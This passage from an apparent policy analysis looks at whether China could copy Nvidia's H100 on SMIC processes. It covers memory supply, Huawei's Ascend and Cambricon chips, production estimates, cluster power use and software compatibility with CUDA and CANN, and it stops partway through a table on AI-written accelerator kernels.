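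Notebookcheck calls the 910C "somewhat shoddily packaged" and prone to thermal problems. Huawei reportedly put the chip's two processor dies on separate interposers and connected them through the substrate, which is easier to build but makes the link between the dies slower. A copy of the H100 would have a single die and need no such link. Its die and five memory stacks would cover about 1,400 mm², less than twice the area a lithography machine can print at once. A Blackwell copy on N+3 would be much harder to package because its processor dies and memory would cover about 2,800 mm². TSMC is moving further ahead and plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the printable area in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

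Interposer capacity looks manageable for an H100 copy. About 29 interposers of the H100's size fit on a wafer. At an 80% yield, a million copies a year would take about 43,000 interposer wafers, or 3,600 a month.

### LogicFolding and hybrid bonding

Huawei's die-stacking technique, LogicFolding, depends on hybrid bonding. The manufacturer polishes two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, aligns their copper pads, and presses them together so that the copper and the insulation around it bond directly. Without solder bumps, the connections can be much closer together. A signal can then take a short vertical path to the other die instead of a long horizontal wire, which saves time and power. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone processor uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed.

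China has better access to bonding machines than to lithography machines. According to Epoch AI, US export controls don't cover the machines that bond wafers and dies, although they do cover the equipment that fills vertical connections with copper. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory.

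Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Yield is one reason. At the defect rate Epoch AI assumes for SMIC, if Huawei bonded untested dies, both dies would work in 49% of phone-chip stacks but in only about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies. Spare computing blocks and testing before bonding would raise the yield, but heat would still be a problem, and an accelerator needs far more current than a phone chip. Huawei is evidently working on supplying that current, since another of its ISSCC papers describes a stacked voltage regulator for AI processors.

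LogicFolding would not help much with copying the H100, because engineers would have to redo the circuit's layout and timing across two layers. It may be more useful for bringing memory closer to the processor. Doubling a die's width doubles the edge available for HBM interfaces but quadruples the area that needs data. Memory bonded directly on top of the processor could connect across the whole surface, which would ease the bandwidth problem but not the shortage of memory dies.

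### How many copies the memory would allow

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which 750,000 will be 950PRs with no HBM. The table shows how many H100 copies the HBM in the other 750,000 could supply, at 80 gigabytes per copy.

| Source of HBM in 2026 | Ascend chips | HBM (million gigabytes) | H100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean stockpile | 430,000 | 55 | 690,000 |
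| CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 23 | 290,000 |
| Smuggling in 2026 | 80,000 | 8 | 100,000 |
| **Total** | **750,000** | **86** | **1.1 million** |

The stockpile can be used only once, so sustainable output is closer to 400,000 chips a year, or 290,000 without smuggling. If CXMT made only 24-gigabyte stacks, the copyist could fit four on each chip instead of five smaller ones, but output without smuggling would fall to 240,000.

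Even these figures may be too high, since they assume that Chinese HBM was already reaching finished accelerators in quantity this year. The Decoder reports a similar forecast from SemiAnalysis of 2 million CXMT stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates, so the agreement is weak evidence.

In 2026, China clearly runs out of high-bandwidth memory before it runs out of logic dies. Each SMIC wafer yields about 16 finished accelerators, so 290,000 copies would take only about 1,500 wafers a month, less than a tenth of even the lower estimate of China's advanced capacity.

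By 2028, the limits set by memory supply and wafer capacity could be much closer. Epoch AI says that ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply that year would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, which implies a supply of about 270 million gigabytes. After packaging losses, that would be enough memory for 2.7 million H100 copies, which would need about 14,000 SMIC wafers a month. That is 70% of the lower estimate of China's current advanced capacity, but about a sixth of the 80,000 wafers that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027.

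Those copies would have about as much computing power as 2 million H100s, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to get just under 1 million H100-equivalents from the same memory. The copies would provide more computing power mainly because each has only 80 gigabytes of memory, which limits the models they can run efficiently. Huawei could make the same tradeoff by putting less memory in its own accelerators.

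On the schedules estimated earlier, a port that began in December 2026 would not reach volume production until 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI thinks CXMT's HBM capacity could grow tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030, to about 300,000 wafers a month, three times the forecast for 2028. If output also tripled, there would be enough memory for about 8 million copies a year. Making the processor dies for that many copies would take 42,000 SMIC wafers a month. SMIC would also need those wafers for phones and Ascend chips, so processor dies would probably run out before memory. If CXMT fell two or three years behind its plans, memory would still limit production more than processor dies when the first copies were ready.

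## Huawei's Ascend chips as evidence for the indigenous route

A Chinese copy of the H100 would take years to develop, but Huawei already sells accelerators of its own design. American sanctions cut it off from TSMC in 2020, so it had to move their production to SMIC. Its Ascend line is therefore the closest thing to a natural experiment on what a state's own designers can do without EUV.

### From the Ascend 910 to the 910B

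Huawei released the Ascend 910 in 2019. TSMC made the processor die on a version of its 7nm process that used EUV for a few layers. Its best model could do 320 trillion operations a second (320 teraflops) in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. That rated speed was slightly higher than that of Nvidia's A100, which came out a year later, but CSET notes that the 910 performed worse in practice.

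The United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, and a year later it extended the restrictions to foreign foundries that use American technology. TSMC then had to stop making the 910. SMIC made the chip's successor, the 910B, on its N+2 process. The 910B first appeared in Huawei's technical documents in October 2022, and CSET doubts that Huawei marketed it before early 2023.

| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
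|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | Late 2022 or early 2023 |
| Process | TSMC 7nm, with some EUV | SMIC N+2, without EUV |
| Processor die | 456 mm² | About 665 mm² |
| Active AI cores | 30–32 | 20–25 |
| Clock speed of best model | About 1.2 GHz | About 1.8 GHz |
| Peak speed in FP16 | 320 teraflops | 400 teraflops |
| Main shared cache | 32 MB | 192 MB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |

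Two of these figures are inferences. TechInsights lists a 910 with 32 cores that reached 256 teraflops at 1.0 GHz, so the 320-teraflop model must have run at about 1.2 GHz. The 910B's die area comes from the later 910C, which has two dies of about 665 mm². xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* describes each of them as like the 910B's die.

Huawei redesigned the chip for the 910B rather than porting the 910's design. Photographs in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* show large differences between the two dies, including fewer cores on the 910B. CSET had suggested that Huawei either switched off cores that SMIC couldn't make reliably or removed some to fit more chips on each wafer. The photographs suggest that Huawei removed cores, but the die seems to have grown anyway.

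Huawei used the space for other things, including an extra 160 MB of shared cache, which would take up about 60 mm² at N+2's cell sizes. Each core also gained a second vector unit, which does the simpler arithmetic between matrix multiplications. The functions of the 910's separate input-output die probably moved onto the main die.

The 910B does about 14% less FP16 arithmetic per square millimetre than the 910's processor die did, even though its clock is about 50% faster. The improvement in total speed is also smaller than the reported 80 teraflops. CSET attributes 40 of those teraflops to the faster clock and 20 to the second vector unit. The other 20 were added when Huawei began to include the vector units' work in its peak figure.

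The faster clock probably increased power consumption. Huawei rated the 910 at 310 watts, and evokernel-specs' *昇腾 910B*, a page in a database of accelerators, lists the 910B at 400 watts. But the same page lists 32 cores and 320 teraflops, so its figures may mix the two chips' specifications.

Huawei's experience is the closest precedent for copying an advanced AI chip, though Huawei had an easier task. It owned the RTL and test benches, employed the original designers, and was moving between two 7nm-class processes, whereas a port of the H100 would have to go from a 5nm-class process to a 7nm-class one. Huawei still needed at least two years, or more than three if it began work when the United States first blacklisted it. The earlier estimate of 41 months for porting the H100 therefore looks reasonable, and perhaps a little short.

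### The TSMC dies in Huawei's chips

Both SMIC and TSMC made dies for the 910B. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through the Chinese firm Sophgo. Sophgo was a working chip designer, although Epoch AI describes it as a shell company, and it denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, the month news emerged that TechInsights had found a TSMC die in a 910B. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

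Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies that it could use in either the 910B or the 910C. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figure. $500 million buys 50,000 wafers at an assumed $10,000 each, and those wafers hold about 4 million dies of 665 mm². At TSMC's defect rate, about 2.5 million of those dies would have no defects, and Huawei could use some of the others by switching off faulty cores.

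People argued for some time about who made the 910C's dies. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* gave the official account that SMIC made them, along with rumours that TSMC had made many before the controls stopped it. The TechInsights teardown described earlier then found TSMC dies inside a 910C.

One teardown can't show where every die came from, but production figures suggest that TSMC made a large share of them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would make 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Each 910C needs two dies. Even if almost half of the 2024 chips were 910Cs, the chips from both years would contain about 2.2 million dies, and making them would take about 2.8 million because one package in five fails. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend chip in both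 years.

SMIC did make Ascend dies in this period. Patel and colleagues expected enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though they expected many of the dies to sit unused for lack of memory. But Huawei's output before 2026 is poor evidence of how many accelerators it could have built from Chinese dies alone, because it also used a stock of TSMC dies, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by about mid-2026.

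The purchases also suggest that Huawei carried out a true port. TSMC's 7nm process and SMIC's N+2 space their gates differently, so the two foundries could make interchangeable dies only if Huawei had prepared a layout for each. Nobody outside the company seems to know how long the second layout took. This port was also easier than porting the H100 would be, because the two processes have almost the same density.

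### The 950 and 960

Huawei announced its next chips in September 2025. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, promised a new generation every year with twice the computing power of the last. He also repeated a warning that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for "a relatively long time".

The first of these was the Ascend 950, with its two smaller dies from SMIC. The 950PR, for processing prompts, was due in the first quarter of 2026. The 950DT, which has faster memory, was due in the fourth quarter.

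The 960 was originally due at the end of 2027. Huawei now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

The table compares each chip with Nvidia's best chip at about the same time. Speeds are in petaflops, or thousands of teraflops. The later rows use FP4, a 4-bit format that is faster but less precise than FP16. Each cell gives Huawei's figure first.

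| Period | Chips | Format | Peak speed (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 910 / V100 | FP16 | 0.32 / 0.125 | 1.2 / 0.9 | 310 / 300 |
| 2022–23 | 910B / H100 | FP16 | 0.40 / 0.99 | 1.6 / 3.35 | 400 / 700 |
| 2024–25 | 910C / B200 | FP16 | 0.78 / 2.25–2.5 | 3.2 / 8 | Unpublished / 1,000 |
| Early 2026 | 950PR card / B300 | FP4 | 1.56 / 13.5 | 1.4 / 8 | Under 600 / 1,400 |
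| Late 2026 | 950DT / Rubin | FP4 | 2 / 35 | 4 / 22 | Unpublished / reportedly 1,800–2,300 |
| 2027 (planned) | 960DT / Rubin | FP4 | 4 / 35 | 9.6 / 22 | Unpublished / reportedly 1,800–2,300 |

Huawei's best chip was well ahead of Nvidia's in 2019 but had less than a tenth of its speed in 2026. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's best chip will be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, a figure that appears to come from dividing the 35 petaflops of Nvidia's Rubin by the two of Huawei's 950. If Huawei's 960DT arrives on its new schedule, Nvidia's chip will be about nine times as fast.

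The 950 is also a smaller advance on the 910C than it appears from Huawei's figures. Most of its gain comes from computing in FP8 and FP4 (8-bit and 4-bit formats), which earlier Ascend chips did not support. In FP16, the best 950DT reaches 547 teraflops, compared with 780 for the 910C. The 950DT has less silicon, but its FP16 speed per square millimetre, about 0.68 teraflops, is still slightly below the 0.70 of the original 910 from 2019.

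Huawei's comparisons can be misleading. Huawei says the Atlas 350, the first card to use the 950PR, is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) reports this as an FP4 comparison. But the H20 has no FP4 circuits, and the ratio matches the two products' FP16 speeds of 425 and 148 teraflops. Nvidia also deliberately made the H20 slow to comply with export controls.

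The H100 is a fairer comparison. The 950DT does about 1 petaflop in FP8, half as much as the H100, from almost the same area of processor silicon. The cut-down H100 port described earlier would reach about 1.5 petaflops on the same SMIC process. That estimate is optimistic, but it suggests that some of Nvidia's advantage comes from its design and would remain if the chips were made at SMIC.

Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, which would give the two chips equal memory bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei was quoting about $37,000 for the 950DT in September. At that price, the 950DT offers only about half the B300's memory bandwidth and a sixth of its FP4 computing power per dollar.

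The Ascend 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory and delivers 2 petaflops in FP8, twice the 950's speed, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The 960PR has the same FP8 speed but delivers 8 petaflops in FP4, which Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, describes as double what people expected. Huawei has also shifted the Ascend 970, due in 2028, towards FP4, raising its FP4 target from 8 petaflops to 14 and lowering its FP8 target from 4 to 3.6. The new FP4 figure would roughly match Nvidia's B300, a 2025 chip. Faster FP4 arithmetic helps with running models that tolerate 4-bit precision but does less for training, which usually needs more.

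Huawei can't get these gains from smaller transistors. The 960 uses the same N+3 process as the 950, and Epoch AI expects the 970's process to be only about 20% denser. Unless Huawei greatly improves the design, it will have to put more silicon in each chip. Tripling the silicon per chip would cut the number of chips from each wafer to a third, so faster chips would not add much to the total computing power SMIC can produce.

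### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues called a reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". They estimated 805,000 by modelling supplies of dies and memory.

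The estimates may differ partly because they cover different things. Kessler was describing production capacity and may have left out chips assembled from the stock of TSMC dies. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 relies partly on data from Patel and colleagues' research firm, so it is not fully independent of their figure.

Epoch AI's memory-based estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. Patel and colleagues had predicted a fall because they expected China to make too little high-bandwidth memory. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total.

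| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | No figure | At most 200,000 | No figure |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Epoch AI | No figure | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Wall Street Journal | No figure | No figure | 1.5 million |

Huawei's statements about its clusters provide a rough check. Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 Atlas 900 systems, each with up to 384 Ascend 910Cs. That is about 115,000 chips. A year later the company reported more than 1,000 systems, or about 384,000 chips. Both totals are compatible with Kessler's limit of 200,000 for 2025, because Huawei could have made many of the chips in other years. Even the larger total is well below the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected in 2025 alone. Huawei may have sold the rest in smaller servers,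 or the estimate may be too high.

Counting chips also hides how slow many of them are. Epoch AI converts its 2026 estimate into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed by the H100's, using FP16 for the 910C and FP8 for the newer chips:

- 430,000 910Cs at 0.79 of an H100 make about 340,000.
- 750,000 950PRs at about half an H100 make about 380,000.
- 320,000 950DTs at about half an H100 make about 160,000.

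The total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share would be no more than 6%. Huawei's real share is probably lower, since customers get less of the theoretical speed from its chips while its software is immature.

Demand exceeds this supply. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for the year. Huawei had been exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt but has shelved its global launch because it can't satisfy customers at home, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

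### What the clusters cost in power

Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, the cloud version of the Atlas 900, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks and reaches 300 petaflops in FP16. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips in one rack and reaches about 180 petaflops.

Huawei's CloudMatrix uses about four times as much electricity as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which works out to about 2.4 times as much energy per operation. An NVL72 draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so the CloudMatrix would draw about 560 kilowatts, or nearly 1.5 kilowatts for each processor and its share of the supporting equipment.

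China can afford the extra electricity. A CloudMatrix reportedly costs $8.2 million, and running it at full power for a year would cost about $390,000 at eight cents a kilowatt-hour. CloudMatrix systems equal to a million H100s would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 0.8 for Nvidia's systems. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, though much of that was solar and wind power, which doesn't run around the clock.

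Some of the extra power goes to the network. Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu, so larger systems need optical links, which use modules to turn electrical signals into light and back. Huawei plans to link up to 4,096 of its 960DT processors with optical engines mounted close to them, and says 5,500 engines would replace 48,000 separate modules. Such modules typically use about 15 watts each, so 48,000 would draw 720 kilowatts, or about 175 watts per processor.

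Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has up to 8,192 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned NVL144 rack and 57 times as many processors. Nvidia at that time counted each of the two dies in a package as a processor, so the Huawei system has 114 times as many if packages are counted. In *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*, Peddie compares systems of similar speed and finds that Nvidia needs five cabinets to reach 18 exaflops (thousands of petaflops) in FP4, while Huawei needs 160 cabinets to reach 16 exaflops.

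If each 950DT uses 600 watts, the upper limit for the 950PR card, the processors in one SuperPoD will draw 4.9 megawatts. About 460 Rubin chips could match the SuperPoD's FP4 speed on 1.1 megawatts or less. By this measure, Huawei needs more than four times as much power for the same arithmetic, a larger disadvantage than the CloudMatrix had.

The bigger system also has a weaker network. In a CloudMatrix, every processor can send data to any other at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't provide that for 8,192 processors, so it connects them in stages, with 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Each processor can send 1 terabyte a second into the network, but data going to a distant group shares links with other traffic. The system will therefore work best on jobs that software can split so that most traffic stays nearby. Huawei hasn't published the figures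 outsiders would need to judge how much speed it loses on other jobs.

Production limits how far this strategy can go. Huawei's largest design for the 950DT joins 64 SuperPoDs into a cluster of about 524,000 chips, but Epoch AI expects the company to make only 320,000 of these chips in 2026. According to Peddie, Huawei plans clusters of more than a million chips for the 960 generation.

These clusters may also still depend on foreign manufacturing. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes the switches that connect the processors, and that Huawei obtains these switches through shell companies. They say the same about Huawei's Kunpeng server processor, which they think uses TSMC's 5nm process. If SMIC had to make all these chips, it would have fewer wafers for Ascend.

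### Did the sanctions fail?

The case that sanctions failed starts with sales. Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei had a replacement for the 910 within about three years of losing TSMC, has increased production every year since 2024, and has brought its next chip forward. Sanctions also gave Huawei a reason to build its own supply chain. Patel and colleagues estimate that its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

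The sales comparison is weak evidence, because Nvidia can't sell its best chips in China. When Chinese developers have a choice, they still prefer Nvidia for the hardest work. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips mainly to run the trained models.

Gaps in the controls also contributed a lot to the growth in production. Huawei used TSMC dies and Korean memory that it had bought through intermediaries or before the rules took effect. Now that it depends more on SMIC, it has cut the silicon in each chip by 40%. The cut is consistent with real limits on Chinese manufacturing whose effects Huawei had postponed.

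Sanctions explain only part of the gap with Nvidia. Rubin's FP4 speed is 17.5 times the 950DT's. Rubin has about twice as much processor silicon and twice as many transistors per square millimetre, which together account for a factor of about four. The remaining factor of more than four comes from differences such as the design of the arithmetic units, the clock speed and the power supply. Better manufacturing helps with some of these too, because smaller transistors use less energy, but Nvidia has also chosen to devote more of its chip to FP4.

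Whether 4% of Nvidia's output counts as failure depends on what the sanctions were for. That share is far too small for China to compete with Nvidia in the world market. But for enforcing a limit on AI training, total computing power matters more than Huawei's market share. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would fill almost nine clusters of 100,000 H100s each, and none of its chips would have to contain American governance logic.

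### Cambricon as a check

Huawei is unusually large and well funded, so its success might be weak evidence of what other firms can do. Cambricon, a Beijing company founded in 2016, is a useful comparison because it is much smaller and has no phone business to support it. The United States blacklisted Cambricon in December 2022, which cut off its access to TSMC, and it too moved to SMIC.

In the first half of 2025, Cambricon's revenue was 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million), more than 40 times that of a year earlier. Patel and colleagues describe its accelerator as popular with Chinese companies, especially ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. No public evidence shows that Cambricon stockpiled TSMC dies as Huawei did. A smaller firm could evidently design an accelerator for SMIC and sell it in large numbers within about three years of losing access to TSMC.

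Cambricon has run into the same manufacturing limits. Press reports in December 2025 said that it planned to make about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but that only about a fifth of its most advanced dies worked. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of their own chips, and they all compete for Chinese memory. Epoch AI expects this competition to reduce Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

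## Software compatibility as the reason to copy

Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips partly because most AI code was written for Nvidia's CUDA platform. A close enough copy of the H100 could run that code unchanged, whereas developers have to recompile or rewrite at least some of it for a Chinese-designed accelerator. Avoiding that work is the strongest reason to copy a chip instead of designing one.

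The release of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 showed how much software compatibility can matter. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tested the model on several chips from the first day. It worked immediately on most of the Nvidia chips with vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models to many users. On AMD's MI355X, each user got one or two tokens a second, slower than most people read. AMD's engineers raised the speed more than a hundredfold in about a month, mainly by replacing generic code with code written for the chip. AMD has sold graphics processors for two decades and can use TSMC's best processes, so a firm without those advantages might have struggled for much longer.

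### The layers of software

When a researcher multiplies two matrices in PyTorch, the most popular AI framework, PyTorch calls one of Nvidia's libraries. The library picks a kernel, a small program written to do that operation quickly on a particular chip. The driver puts the kernel in a queue, and firmware on the chip helps manage the work. The table shows how much each layer depends on the hardware.

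| Layer | Example | What a copy must match |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | Almost nothing, if the layers below work |
| Libraries | cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic, NCCL for communication between chips | Instructions exactly, and core counts and memory speeds roughly, to run fast |
| Compiler | nvcc | Instructions exactly |
| Driver | Nvidia's driver for Linux | Control registers, memory management and command formats |
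| Firmware | Code for the chip's control processors | Control circuits and the key that checks signatures |

Nvidia's compiler first translates a program into PTX, an intermediate language that changes little between generations of chips, and then into machine code for one generation. Another company can write its own translator for PTX. But Nvidia distributes its linear algebra library, cuBLAS, mostly as machine code, so only a chip that closely reproduces Nvidia's instructions can use it directly. The main advantage of a copy over a compatible chip is that it could directly run closed, highly tuned libraries like cuBLAS.

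### Keeping the software working on a copy

Nvidia could try to stop its software from running on copies, for example by releasing a driver that starts only on chips that have the key and certificate of a genuine H100. The copyist would then have to remove the check. Nvidia publishes the source code for the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, but much of the rest is closed, and Nvidia could add new checks with every release.

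The copyist could instead keep an old version of Nvidia's software and maintain its own fork. Nvidia can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and much of the code for new models is open source, so engineers could compile it with the old tools. A team of 200 engineers would cost only $40 million a year at the salaries assumed earlier. The engineers would also have to remove any driver code that depended on the missing governance logic.

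A port with fewer computing blocks would still give correct results but might waste much of its speed. Suppose a kernel splits its work into 132 equal pieces, one for each active block on an H100. The cut-down N+2 port would have about 94 active blocks, so it would need two rounds and take twice as long, despite having only 29% fewer blocks. Engineers would have to retune the libraries, which is difficult without the source code.

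The N+3 port would have less of a problem because it would have about 115 active blocks, and Nvidia's slower PCIe version of the H100 has 114. If the copyist switched off one more block and matched the memory, Nvidia's existing software could treat the copy as a PCIe H100.

Age is a more serious threat to compatibility. In 2025 Nvidia's CUDA 13 dropped support for the V100, a chip from 2017. On the same schedule, support for the H100 would end around 2030, just as the first copies were ready. The fastest H100 code uses instructions that Nvidia left out of Blackwell, and the fastest Blackwell code won't run on an H100. So developers already have to rewrite their most important kernels for each new generation, and by 2030 few may still be writing them for the H100.

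Number formats are changing too. DeepSeek V4 stores most of its parameters in FP4, which the H100 can't compute with directly. Shan and colleagues did not use the original FP4 files at launch on the H200, which has the same processor as the H100. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a smaller version of the model on AMD's MI250, a chip from 2021. The engineers wrote custom kernels, and unpacking the FP4 numbers was one of the main sources of overhead. An H100 copy could run such models, but it would need more and more of the software work that copying was supposed to avoid.

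### CANN and the CUDA-like platforms

Huawei's alternative to CUDA is CANN, which includes a runtime, a compiler and libraries for Ascend chips. An adapter called torch_npu connects CANN to PyTorch, so code that uses only standard PyTorch operations may need few changes. Custom kernels need far more work because programmers write them in Ascend C, where they must divide the data into pieces that fit in a small on-chip memory and schedule each transfer themselves.

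CANN has improved quickly. Shan and colleagues found that CUDA and CANN were the only platforms that properly supported DeepSeek V4 on its release day, whereas only CUDA had been ready for V3 and R1. Huawei began open-sourcing CANN in August 2025. According to Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, DeepSeek also designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind and is reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future chips. Anyone copying the H100 couldn't adapt it to new models in this way without giving up some compatibility.

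A famous model can have support on its release day and still not fully work. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, set up two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of which could also read images, on a server with 16 Ascend 910 processors. Getting both to work took 12 patches to Huawei's version of vLLM. One bug silently corrupted the output when Yu split the model into two stages on different processors. Yu also had to turn off several features that speed up the models, and hardware faults under heavy load sometimes forced a restart. Yu calls the move from CUDA "far from a recompile", though the image-reading version eventually matched its reference scores.

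Many of the bugs appeared only when Yu combined features that Huawei's developers hadn't tested together. A large laboratory that runs one model on thousands of chips has to fix such bugs only once, but a university with dozens of unusual projects could keep finding new ones. Nvidia's software has bugs too. Its serving engine, TensorRT-LLM, corrupted the output of the largest version of V4 for more than a week.

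Other Chinese firms have stayed closer to CUDA. Moore Threads, MetaX and Hygon all offer platforms that let programmers recompile CUDA-style source code, often with few changes. The firms still have to replace Nvidia's closed libraries, and the replacements can be incomplete. Translation layers go further by converting compiled CUDA programs, as the open-source project ZLUDA does for AMD chips. Nvidia's licence restricts such translation, but that would do little to deter a state prepared to copy the chip.

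Developers can also write kernels in a language that hides most of the hardware details. DeepSeek wrote many of V4's kernels in TileLang, one such language. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that these kernels were competitive in speed and that their results were checked against hand-written CUDA code. In September, DeepSeek and Huawei released open-source libraries for Ascend, and DeepSeek said TileLang offered "a simpler programming model" than CUDA, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). Each chip still needs a good compiler, but every program in the language can then benefit from it.

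### Large models on Chinese chips

Chinese chips now serve leading models to the public. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950, where the model already handles substantial traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, most of them cached from earlier requests, and each reply came at about 138 tokens a second (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). The code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell.

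Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after persistent technical problems, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June 2026.

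Huawei has had more success with its own chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend processors. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the 10²⁵ threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But Huawei could call on the engineers who designed the chips and CANN, while DeepSeek had to rely on outside help.

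A project in Shenzhen shows how much poor software can slow chips down. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen government put the cluster at 1,000 chips. With the published open-source settings, the chips achieved only 11.67% of their peak speed. The processors spent about half their time on communication, and some kernels left most of the arithmetic units idle. The team reached 34.22% on the same hardware, nearly three times as fast, by reorganising the work and rewriting kernels.

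That is close to what developers get from Nvidia's chips. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s, though Llama 3's simpler structure made it easier to run efficiently. Huawei reached 30% on about 6,000 Ascend processors with a model more like DeepSeek's (*Pangu Ultra MoE*, 2025). A well-tuned Ascend cluster therefore seems to lose perhaps a quarter of its speed to immature software and slower networks. Copying the H100 would avoid some of that loss, but porting the design to SMIC's N+3 process would reduce the chip's speed by a similar share.

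None of these projects shows that an outside laboratory can train a frontier model from scratch on Ascend. DeepSeek may soon try again, as it reportedly plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main training hardware for its V5 model in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Success would remove much of the remaining software argument for copying Nvidia's chips.

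### AI that writes accelerator code

AI models can increasingly write the kernels that used to require scarce specialists. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on writing 110 common PyTorch operations for six kinds of chip, using Triton, a language similar in purpose to TileLang. The table shows results for Claude Code, a general coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and AutoKernel, a specialised agent running the Chinese model GLM-5.0. The speeds compare Claude Code's correct kernels with each chip's existing code.

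| Chip maker | Claude Code, correct | Claude Code, relative speed | AutoKernel, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% |
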